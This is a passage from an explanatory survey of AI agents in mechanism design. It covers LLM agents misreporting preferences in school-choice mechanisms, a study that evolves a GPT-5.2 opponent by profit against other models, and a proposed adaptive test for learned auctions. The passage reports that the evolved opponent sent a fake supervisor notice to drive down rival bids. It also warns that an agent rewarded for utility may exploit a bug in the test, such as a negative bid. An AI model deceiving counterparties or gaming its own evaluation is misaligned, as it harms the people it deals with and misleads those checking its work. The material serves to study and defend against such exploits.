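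With the two sets of preferences that make misreporting under EADA profitable, agents reported truthfully 87% of the time under EADA and 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, where truthful reporting is always best. People in a comparable experiment did so about 70% and 55% of the time, respectively. Agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and those who did mostly got the same place they would have got by reporting truthfully or one they preferred. Under EADA, few of the agents who misreported did better and many did worse.

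Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too far. They also compared the results with an outcome in which every agent is honest, so some of the losses may come from other agents' misreports. Either way, EADA's complexity protected it only because each agent had to choose a report without testing any. There are only 120 ways to rank five schools, and an agent that could run code could check them all in an instant.

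### Opponents selected by profit alone

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, a study from March, let an opponent improve through trial and error. The opponent was a copy of GPT-5.2 with a prompt that told it how to play, and the target was another model that never changed. The procedure was:

1. Write several variations of each current prompt.
2. Play a number of games with each variation against the target.
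3. Keep the prompts with the highest average profit, and repeat.

No judge assessed the opponent's tactics, and the search had no list of known attacks. In one of the four games, the players bargained over how to split 100 and each had a cost of 30, so a deal left 40 to share. A player who refused every offer got 0. The table shows average profits over 20 games.

| Target | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after | Target's profit against the improved opponent |
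|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Every target lost money on average, although any of them could have refused. For GPT-5.2, the two profits add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that it turned down about seven of the 20 deals and accepted very bad terms in the rest.

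The opponent also learned to win first-price auctions at low prices. Both bidders valued the item at 30, and in one example the opponent sent a fake notice from a supervisor claiming that the system would reset any bid above 3 to zero. Such tricks need a channel for messages, which a sealed-bid auction doesn't have. But the method can still be used there, because it needs only the profit from each attempt, which a bidder who can query a learned auction has.

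Wang and colleagues also had each target summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. The targets then earned between 1.55 and 9.30 against the same opponent in the bargaining game. When the opponent started a new search against the improved targets, most still did well, but a minority needed further rounds.

### A test that adapts to the auction

No published study appears to have used an AI agent to search for misreports in a learned auction. Recent papers, including Kong and colleagues (November 2026) and *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (October 2026), still measure regret with a search that the researchers fix in advance. The pieces of an adaptive test exist, though, and a tester could combine them as follows.

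1. Freeze the network and its code, and publish a digital fingerprint of both. State the distribution of values and the range of allowed bids.
2. State what the agent can see (the weights, or only answers to queries) and what it can spend, in computing hours and number of queries.
3. Draw two fresh sets of valuation profiles. Give the first to the agent to work on and hide the second.
4. Run the standard searches and give the agent the results. A search that ends below the single-item lower bound has failed, as ALGnet's own test did in the 3 × 10 setting.
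5. Let the agent write a search program, see how much utility it gains, and revise it until the budget runs out. Several agents working separately are less likely to get stuck on the same idea.
6. Repeat the exercise on copies of the network with a planted flaw, such as a discount for bids in a narrow range. The share of flaws the agent finds is an estimate of its detection rate for flaws of that kind.
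7. Run the agent's final program on the hidden profiles. Report the mean, the 99th percentile and the maximum of the regret, along with a curve of the regret found against the budget spent.

The tester should recompute every gain with separate code. An agent rewarded for utility may find a bug in the test instead of a flaw in the auction, for example by submitting a negative bid that the software fails to reject.

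A misreport that passes this check proves a violation. In the 3 × 10 setting, the proof consists of the 30 numbers in the valuation profile and the ten in the misreport. Anyone with access to the network can verify it by running the network once with the honest bid and once with the misreport, then comparing the bidder's utilities. They don't need to trust the agent or know how it found the misreport.

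A test that finds no profitable misreport shows only that this agent didn't find one with the access and budget it had. If the curve in the last step is still rising when the budget runs out, the budget was too small. If the curve is flat, the agent may have found all the profitable misreports or run out of new ones to try. A designer who retrains the network on the misreports needs to run a new search from the beginning, because the old results apply only to the network before retraining.
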